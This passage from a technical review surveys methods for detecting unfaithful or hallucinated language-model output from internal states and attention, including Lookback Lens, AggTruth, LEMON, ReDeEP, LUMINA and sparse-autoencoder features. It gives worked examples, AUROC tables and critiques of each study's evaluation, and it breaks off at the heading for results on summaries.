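where d(P, R) is the average distance between a point in the prompt and a point in the response, and the other two terms are the average distances within each text. For example, if the prompt's points lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the response's at 4 and 6, the average distance between the texts is 4 and the distance within each is 2, so D = 8 − 2 − 2 = 4. If the response's points move to 8 and 10, D rises to 12.

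Oblovatny and colleagues found that unfaithful responses tended to be closer to the prompt than faithful ones, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that a correct answer requires the model to transform the input, while a "lazy" one stays near it. They illustrate this with question answering. The explanation is less convincing for summaries, because a summary that copies a sentence from the article requires little transformation but is usually faithful.

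How the method chooses attention heads also makes the finding harder to interpret. It ranks the heads by how well a small distance predicts an error in the training data, then averages the distances from the top-ranked heads, using six at most. Such a detector could work even if unfaithful responses were closer to the prompt in only a few heads and further away in many others.

In a second version, a small neural network compresses the points before the method measures the distance. Training adjusts this network to increase the distance for faithful responses and reduce it for unfaithful ones. The researchers compared both versions with earlier detectors on RAGTruth. The table gives AUROC for summaries, with the result for question answering in brackets:

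| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with trained network | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.66 (0.87) | 0.66 (0.80) |
| Distance, without it | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.64 (0.77) | 0.60 (0.77) |
| SAPLMA | 0.64 (0.73) | 0.71 (0.84) | 0.47 (0.71) |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.64 (0.65) | 0.66 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.77) |
| Perplexity | 0.65 (0.59) | 0.62 (0.67) | 0.59 (0.63) |

Every method that used internal states had a lower AUROC on summaries than on answers, often by more than 0.10. The trained distance was the best method on summaries for two of the three models, but its AUROC there never exceeded 0.71.

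The attention-pooling probe had worked best for CH-Wang and colleagues, but on summaries it was only about as good as perplexity, which needs no training and uses only the probabilities of the tokens. The new test was harder for the probe in some ways. RAGTruth has only 943 summaries per model for training and testing together, and the probe read only the 16th layer. It also had to detect errors that ordinary chat models made without the sampling CH-Wang and colleagues had used to produce more errors.

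### Following a prediction through the layers

A model's hidden state changes at every layer as the model computes its next token. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) use this sequence of changes to look for errors.

Multiplying the hidden state at any layer by the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the Eastmere summary, the highest-scoring tokens after "after a" might be "lorry", "storm" and "survey". The method uses the differences between the top token and those scoring just below it to define a small set of directions, and it tracks only the part of the hidden state that lies along them.

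Let p_b be this part at layer b. The set of directions changes from one group of layers to the next, so a rotation, R_b, lines up the old set with the new one. The size of the step between two layers is then

s_b = ‖p_(b+1) − R_b p_b‖.

The method also measures how sharply the path turns and how fast the directions change. A small neural network takes these measurements for all tokens and layers as input and estimates the probability that the response is unfaithful.

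Jeong and colleagues tested the method with prompts from HaluEval, but they had five models write their own responses, so the errors were organic. ChatGPT supplied the labels. Each network trained on 80% of the prompts for one task and one model, and the table gives AUROC on the rest:

| Model | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
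| Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.59 | 0.62 |

For all five models, errors were harder to detect in summaries than in answers to questions, and hardest to detect in dialogue, at 0.52 to 0.58. The researchers attribute the difference between summaries and answers to the kind of error. In question answering, an error often coincided with a sudden large movement within a few layers. Summaries tended to contain small factual changes, and when the movement was spread over many layers, it looked much like that of a faithful summary.

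Mistakes in the labels may also have lowered the scores. If half of the summaries were faulty and ChatGPT mislabelled a random 20% of all the summaries, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 would appear to score 0.59. Even after correcting for this, the method would be only moderately good at finding unfaithful summaries.

An attempt to correct the errors also worked better on answers than on summaries. The method returns to the token with the most suspicious movement and has the model rewrite the text from there, while limiting the size of the step at one layer. For Llama 3, this reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 15.1% to 7.7%, but the share of hallucinated summaries only from 45.8% to 44.6%. The researchers applied it only to responses already labelled as hallucinated, so these figures don't include any damage it might do to faithful ones.

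### Moving to a new dataset

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B from 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries, about half of them unfaithful. It classified 74% of the test cases correctly. A similar classifier for Vicuna-7B, a model derived from Llama, reached 78%.

The Llama classifier's accuracy fell to 53% on HaluEval, which Wang and colleagues used to test for factual errors. A classifier trained on HaluEval scored 76% on that dataset and 52% on the summaries. Both the task and the definition of an error differed between the datasets, so these results don't show how well a classifier trained on one set of summaries would work on another. Vicuna's results in this test are identical to Llama's in every cell, which suggests a copying error, so only one model's results are usable.

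A similar drop occurs in question answering, even when both datasets label errors relative to a supplied text. Ridder and Schilling trained four-layer networks on the hidden states of models answering questions about recent events. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which matched human labels on 98% of 274 sampled sentences. On balanced test sets from the same dataset, the networks' accuracy was about 60% to 66% for Llama-2-7B, 67% to 75% for Mistral-7B, and no better than guessing for the chat version of Llama-2-13B.

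The researchers then tested these networks on RAGTruth. Accuracy was 50% to 53% for Llama-2-7B and 55% to 57% for Mistral-7B. Networks trained on RAGTruth and tested on the new dataset did slightly better, at 50% to 55% for Llama-2-7B and 58% to 64% for Mistral-7B. RAGTruth includes other tasks as well as question answering, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of task.

Part of the original accuracy may also come from recognising whether the model admitted that it didn't know, which summarisation doesn't involve. Half of the balanced data consisted of questions that the supplied passage couldn't answer, and on those a detector mainly has to recognise such admissions. Networks trained on these questions alone reached 82% to 87% for Llama-2-7B and nearly 100% for Mistral-7B.

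Questions that the passage could answer resemble summarisation more closely. Networks trained and tested only on those questions reached 75% to 78% accuracy for Llama-2-7B and 69% to 71% for Mistral-7B. But when Ridder and Schilling trained networks on answerable questions, adding unanswerable ones to the test was enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, even though the models, subject matter and labelling method stayed the same.

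## Does attention to the source reveal unfaithful text?

When a summariser mentions a lorry that isn't in the article, its attention heads might be giving less weight to the article at that point and more to the summary's own earlier words. Chuang and colleagues tested this hypothesis with Lookback Lens, a detector that uses attention weights but not hidden states. This approach is better suited to detecting unfaithful text than looking for signs of falsehood or indecision, because it examines how the model uses the source.

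### The lookback ratio

Suppose that a model has N source tokens in its input and has written m summary tokens. For the next token, one attention head gives a share a of its weight to the source and the remaining 1 − a to the summary. The average weight is then a/N per source token and (1 − a)/m per summary token. The lookback ratio is

r = (a/N) / (a/N + (1 − a)/m).

It ranges from 0, when the head ignores the source, to 1, when it ignores the summary.

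For example, suppose the source has 500 tokens and the summary so far has 20. If 60% of a head's attention goes to the source, the average attention per token is 0.6/500 = 0.0012 for the source and 0.4/20 = 0.02 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.0012/0.0212, or about 0.06. At 90%, the averages are 0.0018 and 0.005, and the ratio is about 0.26. The ratio is low even at 90% because the attention to the source is averaged over 25 times as many tokens as the attention to the summary.

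The ratio also depends on the lengths of the article and the summary. If the summary reaches 100 tokens and the head still gives 60% of its attention to the source, the ratio is 0.23, almost as high as for 90% earlier in the summary. If the article has 1,000 tokens and the summary 20, 60% gives a ratio of only 0.03. A classifier that uses these ratios therefore also has information about the article's length and how far the summary has progressed. If errors are more common late in a summary, the classifier could use this information to predict them without detecting any change in the model's use of the source.

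Lookback Lens computes the ratio for each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads and averages it over the tokens of a span. A logistic regression then uses these averages to estimate the probability that the span is faithful.

### Marked spans and sliding windows

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans in the responses and judged only 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Human evaluators agreed with its verdicts on 68 of 70 sampled XSum summaries, but they did not check where the marked spans began and ended.

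In the easier test, the detector received spans whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked. It had to separate the errors from the text before the first error, the text after the last one, and responses with no errors. In the harder test, it scored every run of eight tokens, and a run counted as faulty if it overlapped an error at all.

The table gives AUROC on the summaries for detectors trained on question answering. The entailment model is an early text-based checker from Vectara, which had its own training data:

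| Detector | Marked spans | Sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| Entailment model | 0.766 | 0.571 |

The sliding windows are the realistic test, because nobody has marked the errors in a new summary. They are harder partly because they mix faithful and unfaithful words. An error three tokens long makes ten windows count as unfaithful, and two of those contain only one of its tokens. With marked spans, the detector may also be able to use position as a clue, since a faithful span often starts at the beginning of the response.

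Lookback Lens clearly outperformed hidden states on the windows, but its score of 0.661 is still modest. The comparison with the entailment model is less informative, because eight tokens from the middle of a sentence often don't contain a claim that a text-based checker can verify.

### A suspiciously good score for hidden states

The ranking on sliding windows reverses when the detectors are trained and tested on summaries alone. The hidden-state classifier scored 0.952, compared with 0.853 for Lookback Lens. But the hidden-state classifier scored only 0.833 on the marked spans, which should be easier.

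The way Chuang and colleagues divided the data may explain this. They used two-fold validation, training a detector on one half of the examples and testing it on the other. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, and they do not say whether they kept all the windows from one summary in the same half. If they split a summary's windows between the halves, many test windows had near-copies in the training data. A detector that reads hidden states would easily recognise such copies, since each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers that reflect the words themselves.

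Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *AggTruth*. Their hidden-state classifier for the same model and layer scored 0.981 in cross-validation on CNN/DailyMail windows but only 0.691 on XSum. The change in article style may explain some of that drop, but the in-domain scores are still weak evidence that hidden states detect unfaithful text better than attention does.

### Heads that look back less

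The trained classifier only partly matched the original hypothesis that less attention to the source means more errors. It gave some heads negative weights, so a higher lookback ratio in those heads made it less confident that the text was faithful. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the summary consistent with itself, so they should attend to its earlier words.

Heads with positive weights and heads with negative weights both contributed to the result. On the marked spans, the 100 heads with the most positive weights reached an AUROC of 0.754, and the 100 with the most negative weights reached 0.744. The 100 with the largest weights of either sign reached 0.828, close to the 0.853 for all 1,024 heads.

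This doesn't prove that many heads attend less to the source when the text is faithful, because Matys and colleagues found that the heads' signals were highly correlated, and a regression can give one of several correlated inputs a negative weight to correct for the others. When they compared average attention directly, heads usually attended more to the source in faithful text than in unfaithful text, in most of their models and datasets. That supports the original hypothesis as an average tendency, though differences in position could explain part of the gap.

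### Choosing better continuations

A detector that works during generation can also help prevent errors. Chuang and colleagues had the model sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, used Lookback Lens to score how likely each was to be faithful, and kept the highest-scoring one. They repeated this until the summary was complete.

The method needs continuations of several tokens because a model computes its attention before it generates the next word. After "The bridge will close after a", the attention weights are the same whether the model generates "lorry" or "vote". That word affects attention only from the following step onwards.

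The researchers trained the detector on CNN/DailyMail summaries and tested this guided decoding on 1,000 XSum articles, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| How the model chose its words | Correct summaries |
|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 49.0% |
| Guided by hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% |
| Guided by Lookback Lens | 58.6% |
| Guided by the entailment model | 59.0% |

Using Lookback Lens to choose among sampled continuations reduced the number of faulty summaries from 510 to 414. The hidden-state classifier chose from continuations sampled in the same way and made no difference, so sampling several continuations doesn't explain the improvement.

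Lookback Lens needed about 1,000 labelled summaries to match an entailment model trained on roughly 731,000 examples. However, the result depends on continuation length. With four tokens, Lookback Lens reached 53.2% and the entailment model reached 57.3%. With sixteen tokens, Lookback Lens reached 57.7% and the entailment model reached 62.1%. The entailment model probably benefits from seeing more complete claims.

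The judge may also slightly favour Lookback Lens, since GPT-4o had labelled its training data. The XSum test measured only whether summaries were correct, so it doesn't show whether the guided summaries became less informative. Guided decoding is also slow, because the model generates several continuations for each one it keeps. But the improvement is better evidence of a useful signal than the AUROC alone, since the detector had to work on new articles and a different style of summary.

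### Adding up attention to the source

Matys and colleagues simplified the signal in AggTruth. In the main version, each head's score is the total attention it gives to the passage, so the two heads in the worked example would score 0.6 and 0.9. AggTruth counts only the passage as context, whereas Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt, including the instructions. The AggTruth score tends to fall as the summary grows and more tokens compete for attention, so it also depends on the position in the summary.

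They tested AggTruth on eight-token windows, with GPT-4o labels. The table gives AUROC on XSum summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat, first for detectors trained on question answering and then for detectors trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries:

| Detector | Trained on answers | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AggTruth, total attention | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.603 | 0.691 |

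Detectors that used attention did better than those that used hidden states when they were trained on answers and tested on summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, too, AggTruth scored 0.710 and Lookback Lens 0.681, compared with 0.623 for hidden states. But the three were nearly tied on XSum when they were trained on other summaries. For someone who already has labelled summaries, this experiment gives little reason to prefer attention to hidden states.

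AggTruth's lead after training on answers also depends on which heads it uses. With all the heads, its AUROC on XSum was 0.582, below that of Lookback Lens. It reached 0.670 only when a selection procedure cut the number of heads by about half. The researchers tried several procedures and reported the one with the best results across the test sets, so the score probably overestimates how well AggTruth would do on new data.

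Other versions of AggTruth measure how a head spreads its attention over the passage or how much it differs from the other heads in its layer. One of these, trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.689 on that model's XSum summaries and 0.722 on its CNN/DailyMail summaries. For Gemma 2, no version exceeded 0.651 on either set, so the newer models in the study weren't consistently easier to check.

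The labels also differ between the two papers, even though both had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and used GPT-4o as the judge. Chuang and colleagues found that 49.6% of the summaries were correct, while Matys and colleagues found 74.4%. Differences in the prompts and the sampled articles may explain the gap, but its size makes it risky to compare scores directly between the papers.

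### The same signal in different heads

A lookback classifier learns patterns specific to particular heads, such as head 13 in layer 30. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) showed that these patterns don't carry over to other models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so one can compare their heads position by position. For a token that both models hallucinated, the correlation between their lookback ratios was 0.04. Across 104 such tokens, it never exceeded 0.19.

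Chuang and colleagues had dealt with this problem for Llama-2-13B by fitting a linear regression that estimates the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. Such a mapping requires running both models on the same text. LEMON instead uses a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the numbering of the heads. The network represents the text as a graph in which attention weights connect the tokens. In the version that worked best, the network processes the weights from each head in the same way and averages the results over all heads and layers. It also uses the probability the language model gave to each token that model wrote.

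Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models' responses to RAGTruth's three tasks and tested it on a sixth model, repeating this for each of the six. The table gives AUROC for summaries alone:

| Model under test | LEMON | Token probability | Lookback ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.714 | 0.562 | 0.487 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.703 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.641 | 0.711 | 0.543 |
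| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.486 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.498 |

LEMON averaged 0.66 on summaries and 0.76 on answers to questions, so summaries were again harder. It still did much better than the lookback ratios, which were close to guessing at 0.52. That low score reflects the change of model, so it doesn't contradict the better results Lookback Lens achieved on the model it was trained on.

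Attention accounts for only part of LEMON's success. Averaged over the three tasks, LEMON scored 0.694 with attention and token probabilities, and 0.656 with attention alone. A trained network that used only token probabilities scored 0.645. Attention therefore improves detection when combined with token probabilities, but on its own it is not much better than they are.

The results for Mistral-Nemo and the two Qwen models are less certain because another model, Qwen2.5-32B, supplied their labels. In an audit of 90 responses, Qwen2.5-32B often wrongly flagged supported statements in answers and business descriptions, but did so much less often in summaries.

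### Where attention goes in translation

Lookback Lens, LEMON and the main version of AggTruth all measure how much attention goes to the source, but not which part of the source receives it. Location matters more in encoder-decoder models, which are common in translation and use one network to process the source and another to generate the output. The second network draws on the source through a separate step called cross-attention. The cross-attention weights cover only the source and always add up to 1, so their total is the same for every output word.

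Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tested a detector based on location. It averages the attention weights over all heads and measures their Wasserstein distance from perfectly even attention. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving more weight or moving it further takes more work. For tokens in a row, it is

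D = Σ_i |F_i − i/S|,

where S is the number of source tokens and F_i is the total attention on the first i of them.

Suppose a source has four tokens and all the attention is on the first. F is then 1, 1, 1, 1, while uniform attention would give 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The differences are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so D = 1.5. If all the attention is on the second token, D is only 1.0, because the weight doesn't have to move as far to become uniform. The distance is therefore largest when all the attention is on the first or last token.

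In some failed translations, the decoder stops following the source and keeps attending to an irrelevant token, such as a punctuation mark or the end-of-text marker. To translate correctly, a decoder has to shift its attention through the source as it writes. In a set of 3,414 German-to-English translations, the distance identified translations fully detached from the source with an AUROC of 0.937. Checking whether the same source token received the most attention at every step worked better, with an AUROC of 0.957.

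The distance was much less useful when the decoder still followed part of the source. The AUROC was 0.629 for translations that were strongly but not fully detached from the source, and 0.568 for those with repeated text. The paper's method section treats a small distance as a sign of hallucination, but in its results the hallucinated translations had larger distances on average.

### Attending to the right passage and misreporting it

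Onyshchuk and colleagues then applied the distance to 1,116 summaries from AggreFact, using the cross-attention of T5-base, an older encoder-decoder model. Balanced accuracy was 57.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% on XSum, compared with 69.9% and 74.3% for a version of MiniCheck. The detector's scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose its thresholds on the same summaries they used to evaluate it. A classifier trained on the CNN/DailyMail distances scored 44.2% on XSum, worse than guessing.

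If scores for faithful and unfaithful text are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.629 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Unfaithful summaries were therefore about as hard to recognise as partly detached translations.

The researchers' explanation is that a summariser can attend to the right passage and still distort it. For example, a model might attend closely to "The work will start in March" and still write that the Eastmere repairs will start in April. Its attention could look the same as if it had written the correct month. This fits CH-Wang and colleagues' finding that intrinsic errors were harder to detect than extrinsic ones, although their probes read hidden states rather than attention.

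The explanation is plausible, but Onyshchuk and colleagues didn't test it by comparing different types of error. Their method may also have lost useful information by averaging the heads, since Lookback Lens worked best when it could weight each head separately. AggreFact's summaries come from several summarisers, so T5-base was mostly processing text that another model had written, which could also have weakened the signal.

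Low attention to the source can also mislead. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may spread its attention thinly over a source it is using correctly. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) reports a related problem in clinical summaries, where a language-model judge found about 38% of segments at least partly unsupported. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, only the peak attention to the source predicted errors meaningfully better than chance. The paper suggests that this model may spread its attention widely even when its text is well supported.

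*AgenticSum* (2026), a system for writing clinical summaries, therefore uses attention as only one sign of reliance on the source. It also uses a language model to check whether the source supports each sentence. This check could catch the change from March to April even if the attention weights looked normal.

True additions create a similar difficulty. A model that places Marl Park in Cardiff may attend closely to the park's name and the Welsh charity, then supply the city from memory. Its attention to the source would be high, although the source never names the city. Attention weights don't show what the feed-forward networks added afterwards, so ReDeEP, another detector, combines an attention score with a separate measure of memory use.

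## Can use of the source be told apart from use of memory?

A common explanation for unfaithful text is that a model's parametric knowledge, or memory, overrides the source. If that is right, a detector could measure how much the source and memory each contribute to a response and flag the response when memory seems to dominate. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) and *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) both propose detectors of this kind.

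The approach is promising for detecting details that are true but not in the source, such as the goat's breed, because it tests where a fact came from rather than whether it is false or how uncertain the model was.

Sun and colleagues object to ordinary probes because a hidden state already mixes the influence of the source with that of memory. They try to measure each influence where it enters the model, using attention for the source and the feed-forward networks for memory.

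### Copying heads and the source score

An attention head's attention weights determine which earlier tokens it reads, and a fixed matrix, W_OV, determines what it adds to the hidden state. Some heads, called copying heads, make the model more likely to output the tokens they read. If such a head reads "ferry" in the Eastmere article, the model becomes more likely to output "ferry" as the next word.

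Sun and colleagues identify copying heads from the model's parameters alone, using the matrix

M = W_E W_OV W_U.

Here W_E turns each token into a vector, and W_U turns the head's output into a score for every token. The entry of M in the row and column for "ferry" gives the direct effect of reading "ferry" on that token's score. Mostly positive eigenvalues of M indicate copying. Because M is enormous, the researchers estimate the signs of its eigenvalues from its diagonal entries and a bound on how far the eigenvalues can lie from those entries.

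The source score checks whether the current token resembles what a head has read. For each head, the method takes the 10% of source tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final-layer hidden states. If e is this average and x is the current token's final-layer state, the score is their cosine similarity:

E = e·x / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Ferry" should score highly if the head attends to the sentence about the ferry. "Lorry" should score lower, even if nearly all the head's attention is on the article, because nothing in the article closely resembles it. The lookback ratio would miss that difference because it measures only the amount of attention.

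### The memory score

Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues therefore measure how much each of these networks changes the model's prediction. They convert the hidden state just before the network into probabilities for the next token, p, and do the same with the state just after it, giving q. The memory score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

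JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i/m_i), where m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2.

Suppose a summary has reached "The bridge will close after a". Before the feed-forward step, the model gives "vote" a probability of 0.7, "lorry" 0.2 and "storm" 0.1. Afterwards, it gives "vote" 0.3, "lorry" 0.6 and "storm" still 0.1. The divergence between the two predictions is about 0.09, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 0.69 (no token in common).

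The divergence would also be 0.09 if the network had moved the prediction from "lorry" to "vote". The score measures the size of a change, but not whether the change came from a remembered fact or led the model away from the article. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are only proxies.

### Combining the two scores

ReDeEP adds up the memory scores of selected layers, F, and subtracts the source scores of selected copying heads, A:

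H = α Σ_F P_l − β Σ_A E_a,

where P_l is the memory score at layer l, E_a is the source score of head a, and α and β are positive weights. The average of H over all tokens is the score for the response. A second version works on chunks of text. It pairs each chunk of the response with the source chunk that receives the most attention, and a separate embedding model measures how similar they are.

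The table gives AUROC for the token version on RAGTruth, with all three of its tasks pooled:

| Model | Memory score alone | Source score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Adding the memory score to the source score raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The memory score adds more in the chunk version, where the combined AUROC was 0.746, 0.824 and 0.729 for the same three models. None of these figures measures how well ReDeEP works on summaries. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested the token version on summaries alone, they found an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58.

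The method also needs tuning. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads, the number of layers and the weights separately for each model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the token version used three heads and the feed-forward networks of 30 of the model's 32 layers. Using that many layers fits poorly with their claim that the problem comes from the later ones.

### Do these parts of the model cause the errors?

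Sun and colleagues first compared faithful and unfaithful responses by Llama-2-7B. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average source score was lower for unfaithful responses. Heads with a larger gap also tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41). Memory scores in the later layers were higher for unfaithful responses. But these averages pool three tasks with widely different error rates, so some of the gap may come from differences in the kind of text.

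The researchers then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers and to feed-forward networks in neighbouring layers. The interventions on the copying heads and the five networks changed the probability of faithful responses much more than the control interventions did.

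This is good evidence that the selected parts matter for producing faithful text, but weaker evidence that they cause the errors a model makes without intervention, because a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation. In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward networks whenever a token's score passed a threshold. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting responses with ordinary ones, and report that the change reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

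In another experiment, Sun and colleagues recorded which passage Llama-2-7B attended to most while it wrote unsupported text. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage revealed the error. The model had usually attended to the right passage but failed to use it properly, which complicates the idea that a model neglects its source. Sun and colleagues suggest that some heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, but didn't test this. The unsupported text could still have come from the model's memory, or from misreading the passage.

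### Swapping the source for another document

Yeh and colleagues point out that a score can predict errors without measuring reliance on the source. LUMINA measures this reliance by running the model on the same response twice, once with the real document and once with an unrelated one, and comparing the probabilities for each next token. These probabilities should change if the model is using the document.

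The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy, as Oblovatny and colleagues' detector did, but here it applies to predictions. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that reflects its meaning. With the similarity measure that Yeh and colleagues chose, the source score simplifies to

E = ½ ‖μ − μ′‖²,

where μ is the average embedding, with each embedding scaled to length 1 and weighted by the token's probability given the real document, and μ′ is the same average given the unrelated one.

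Suppose the model gives "March" a probability of 0.9 and "April" 0.1 when it has the Eastmere article, and gives each 0.5 when it has an article about football instead. If the two months' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, E is about 0.03. If the two words had unrelated embeddings, the same change in probability would give an E of 0.16. E therefore stays small when the source settles a choice between similar words, although many errors in summaries concern such details.

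The memory score is based on how late the model settles on its prediction. Let p_l be the probability that layer l gives to the token that ends up most probable, p_L that token's final probability, and H_l the entropy of layer l's prediction, which is high when the layer spreads probability over many tokens. The score is

R = Σ l·(1 − min(p_l/p_L, 1)) / Σ (l/H_l),

where both sums run over all layers except the last. If the final probability is 0.8 and a layer gives only 0.2, the layer contributes 0.75 times its number to the top of the fraction. Late layers therefore count for more. Yeh and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign that the model is adding stored knowledge.

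A high R could also mean that the model has difficulty choosing between two passages of the source. R rises whenever the intermediate layers are undecided, whatever the reason, because higher entropy makes the denominator smaller. When the researchers kept only the entropy part, AUROC on RAGTruth stayed within 0.05 of the full method's for three of the four models. Much of the signal may therefore come from uncertainty rather than memory.

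LUMINA gets its memory score by multiplying R by the probability of the token actually written, divided by that of the most probable token. It then subtracts the source score, giving the two scores equal weight, and averages over the response. Sampling an unlikely word therefore lowers the memory score, even if the word is wrong. In the Eastmere example, "March" and "April" would get the same source score, because that score depends only on the predictions. But the memory score for "April" would be a ninth of that for "March", so the wrong month would look less suspect than the right one.

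### Testing whether the scores measure what they claim to

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions from their interpretation. The source score should be higher when the model has documents than when it doesn't, and higher in summarisation than in question answering. The memory score should be higher without documents, and higher for business descriptions than for summaries. All four predictions held for each of the four models they tested.

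The comparisons with and without documents had very large test statistics, which makes them more convincing than the comparisons between tasks. For Llama-3-8B, the difference in source score between summaries and answers had a t-statistic of 6.35 on more than 65,000 tokens. If the two groups were similar in size, the difference was only about 0.05 standard deviations.

Because of the differences between tasks, LUMINA can also raise its pooled AUROC on RAGTruth by recognising the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.765 for Llama-2-7B, 0.857 for Llama-2-13B, 0.745 for Llama-3-8B and 0.769 for Mistral-7B, which exceeded ReDeEP's for every model except Llama-3-8B. On the answerable questions in Ridder and Schilling's dataset, LUMINA's AUROC was above 0.91 for all three models tested.

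Yeh and colleagues don't report a separate result for summaries, but their error analysis suggests that they are a weak point. They had GPT-5 classify 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA missed, and it attributed 64% of them to generally low scores on summarisation. In such cases, most of the summary follows the article, so a few unsupported words hardly affect the average score. For example, if 7 tokens in a 100-token summary score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.135, and the summary looks less suspect than a faithful one whose tokens all score 0.15.

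### Breaking a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes three steps:

a = encode(h), c = TopK(a), ĥ = decode(c).

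The encoder computes a value for every feature, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and the decoder approximates the original hidden state, h, from those that remain. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each tends to specialise. One might be active for dates and another for place names.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to build a detector called RAGLens. For Llama-2-7B, they used an existing autoencoder that expands the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state to 131,072 features and keeps 192 of them. RAGLens records each feature's highest value in the response, so a feature that is strongly active only at "lorry" can still count, whereas an average would dilute it. On RAGTruth summaries, using the highest value gave an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.751 for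 reading the features only at the last token.

The next step selects about 1,000 features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose half the responses are faulty, and a feature is active in 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Its mutual information with the label is then 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. If the feature were active equally often in both groups, its mutual information would be 0.

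A generalised additive model then turns the selected features into a probability, p, that the response is unfaithful:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(z_j).

Here z_j is the highest value of feature j, and f_j is a curve learned from labelled examples. Because the features' contributions are summed, we can see which features caused the detector to flag a response and where they were active.

### What the features respond to

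GPT-5 described selected features, working from 24 examples of each. It described one in Llama-3.1-8B as responding to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. Another feature is active on words the source supports, and lowers the predicted risk. GPT-5 described a feature in Llama-2-7B as responding to swapped entities and invented details. *HalluSAE* (2026), a later detector, also reports features for shifted numbers and confused entities.

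These descriptions are only approximate. GPT-5 predicted how active the feature for unsupported numbers would be in 24 new examples, using only the feature's description. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the feature's actual activity.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether such a feature depends on the source. In one example, a news article said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving the year, and the summary said "January 1, 2021". A feature for unsupported numbers was active on the date. Its activity dropped sharply when the researchers added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. The summary was the same each time, so the feature must have been responding to the relation between the summary and the article. This is unusually direct evidence for a signal of unfaithfulness, though the researchers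 show only three examples, consisting of one summary, one answer and one business description.

In one example, strengthening a feature that predicts invented numbers unexpectedly prevented one. When Llama-3.1-8B reached the words "at the age of" and the source gave no age, it wrote "25" with the feature set to zero and "an unspecified age" with it set to 20. The feature seems to represent that information is missing rather than cause the error, which is different from memory overriding the source.

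### Results on summaries

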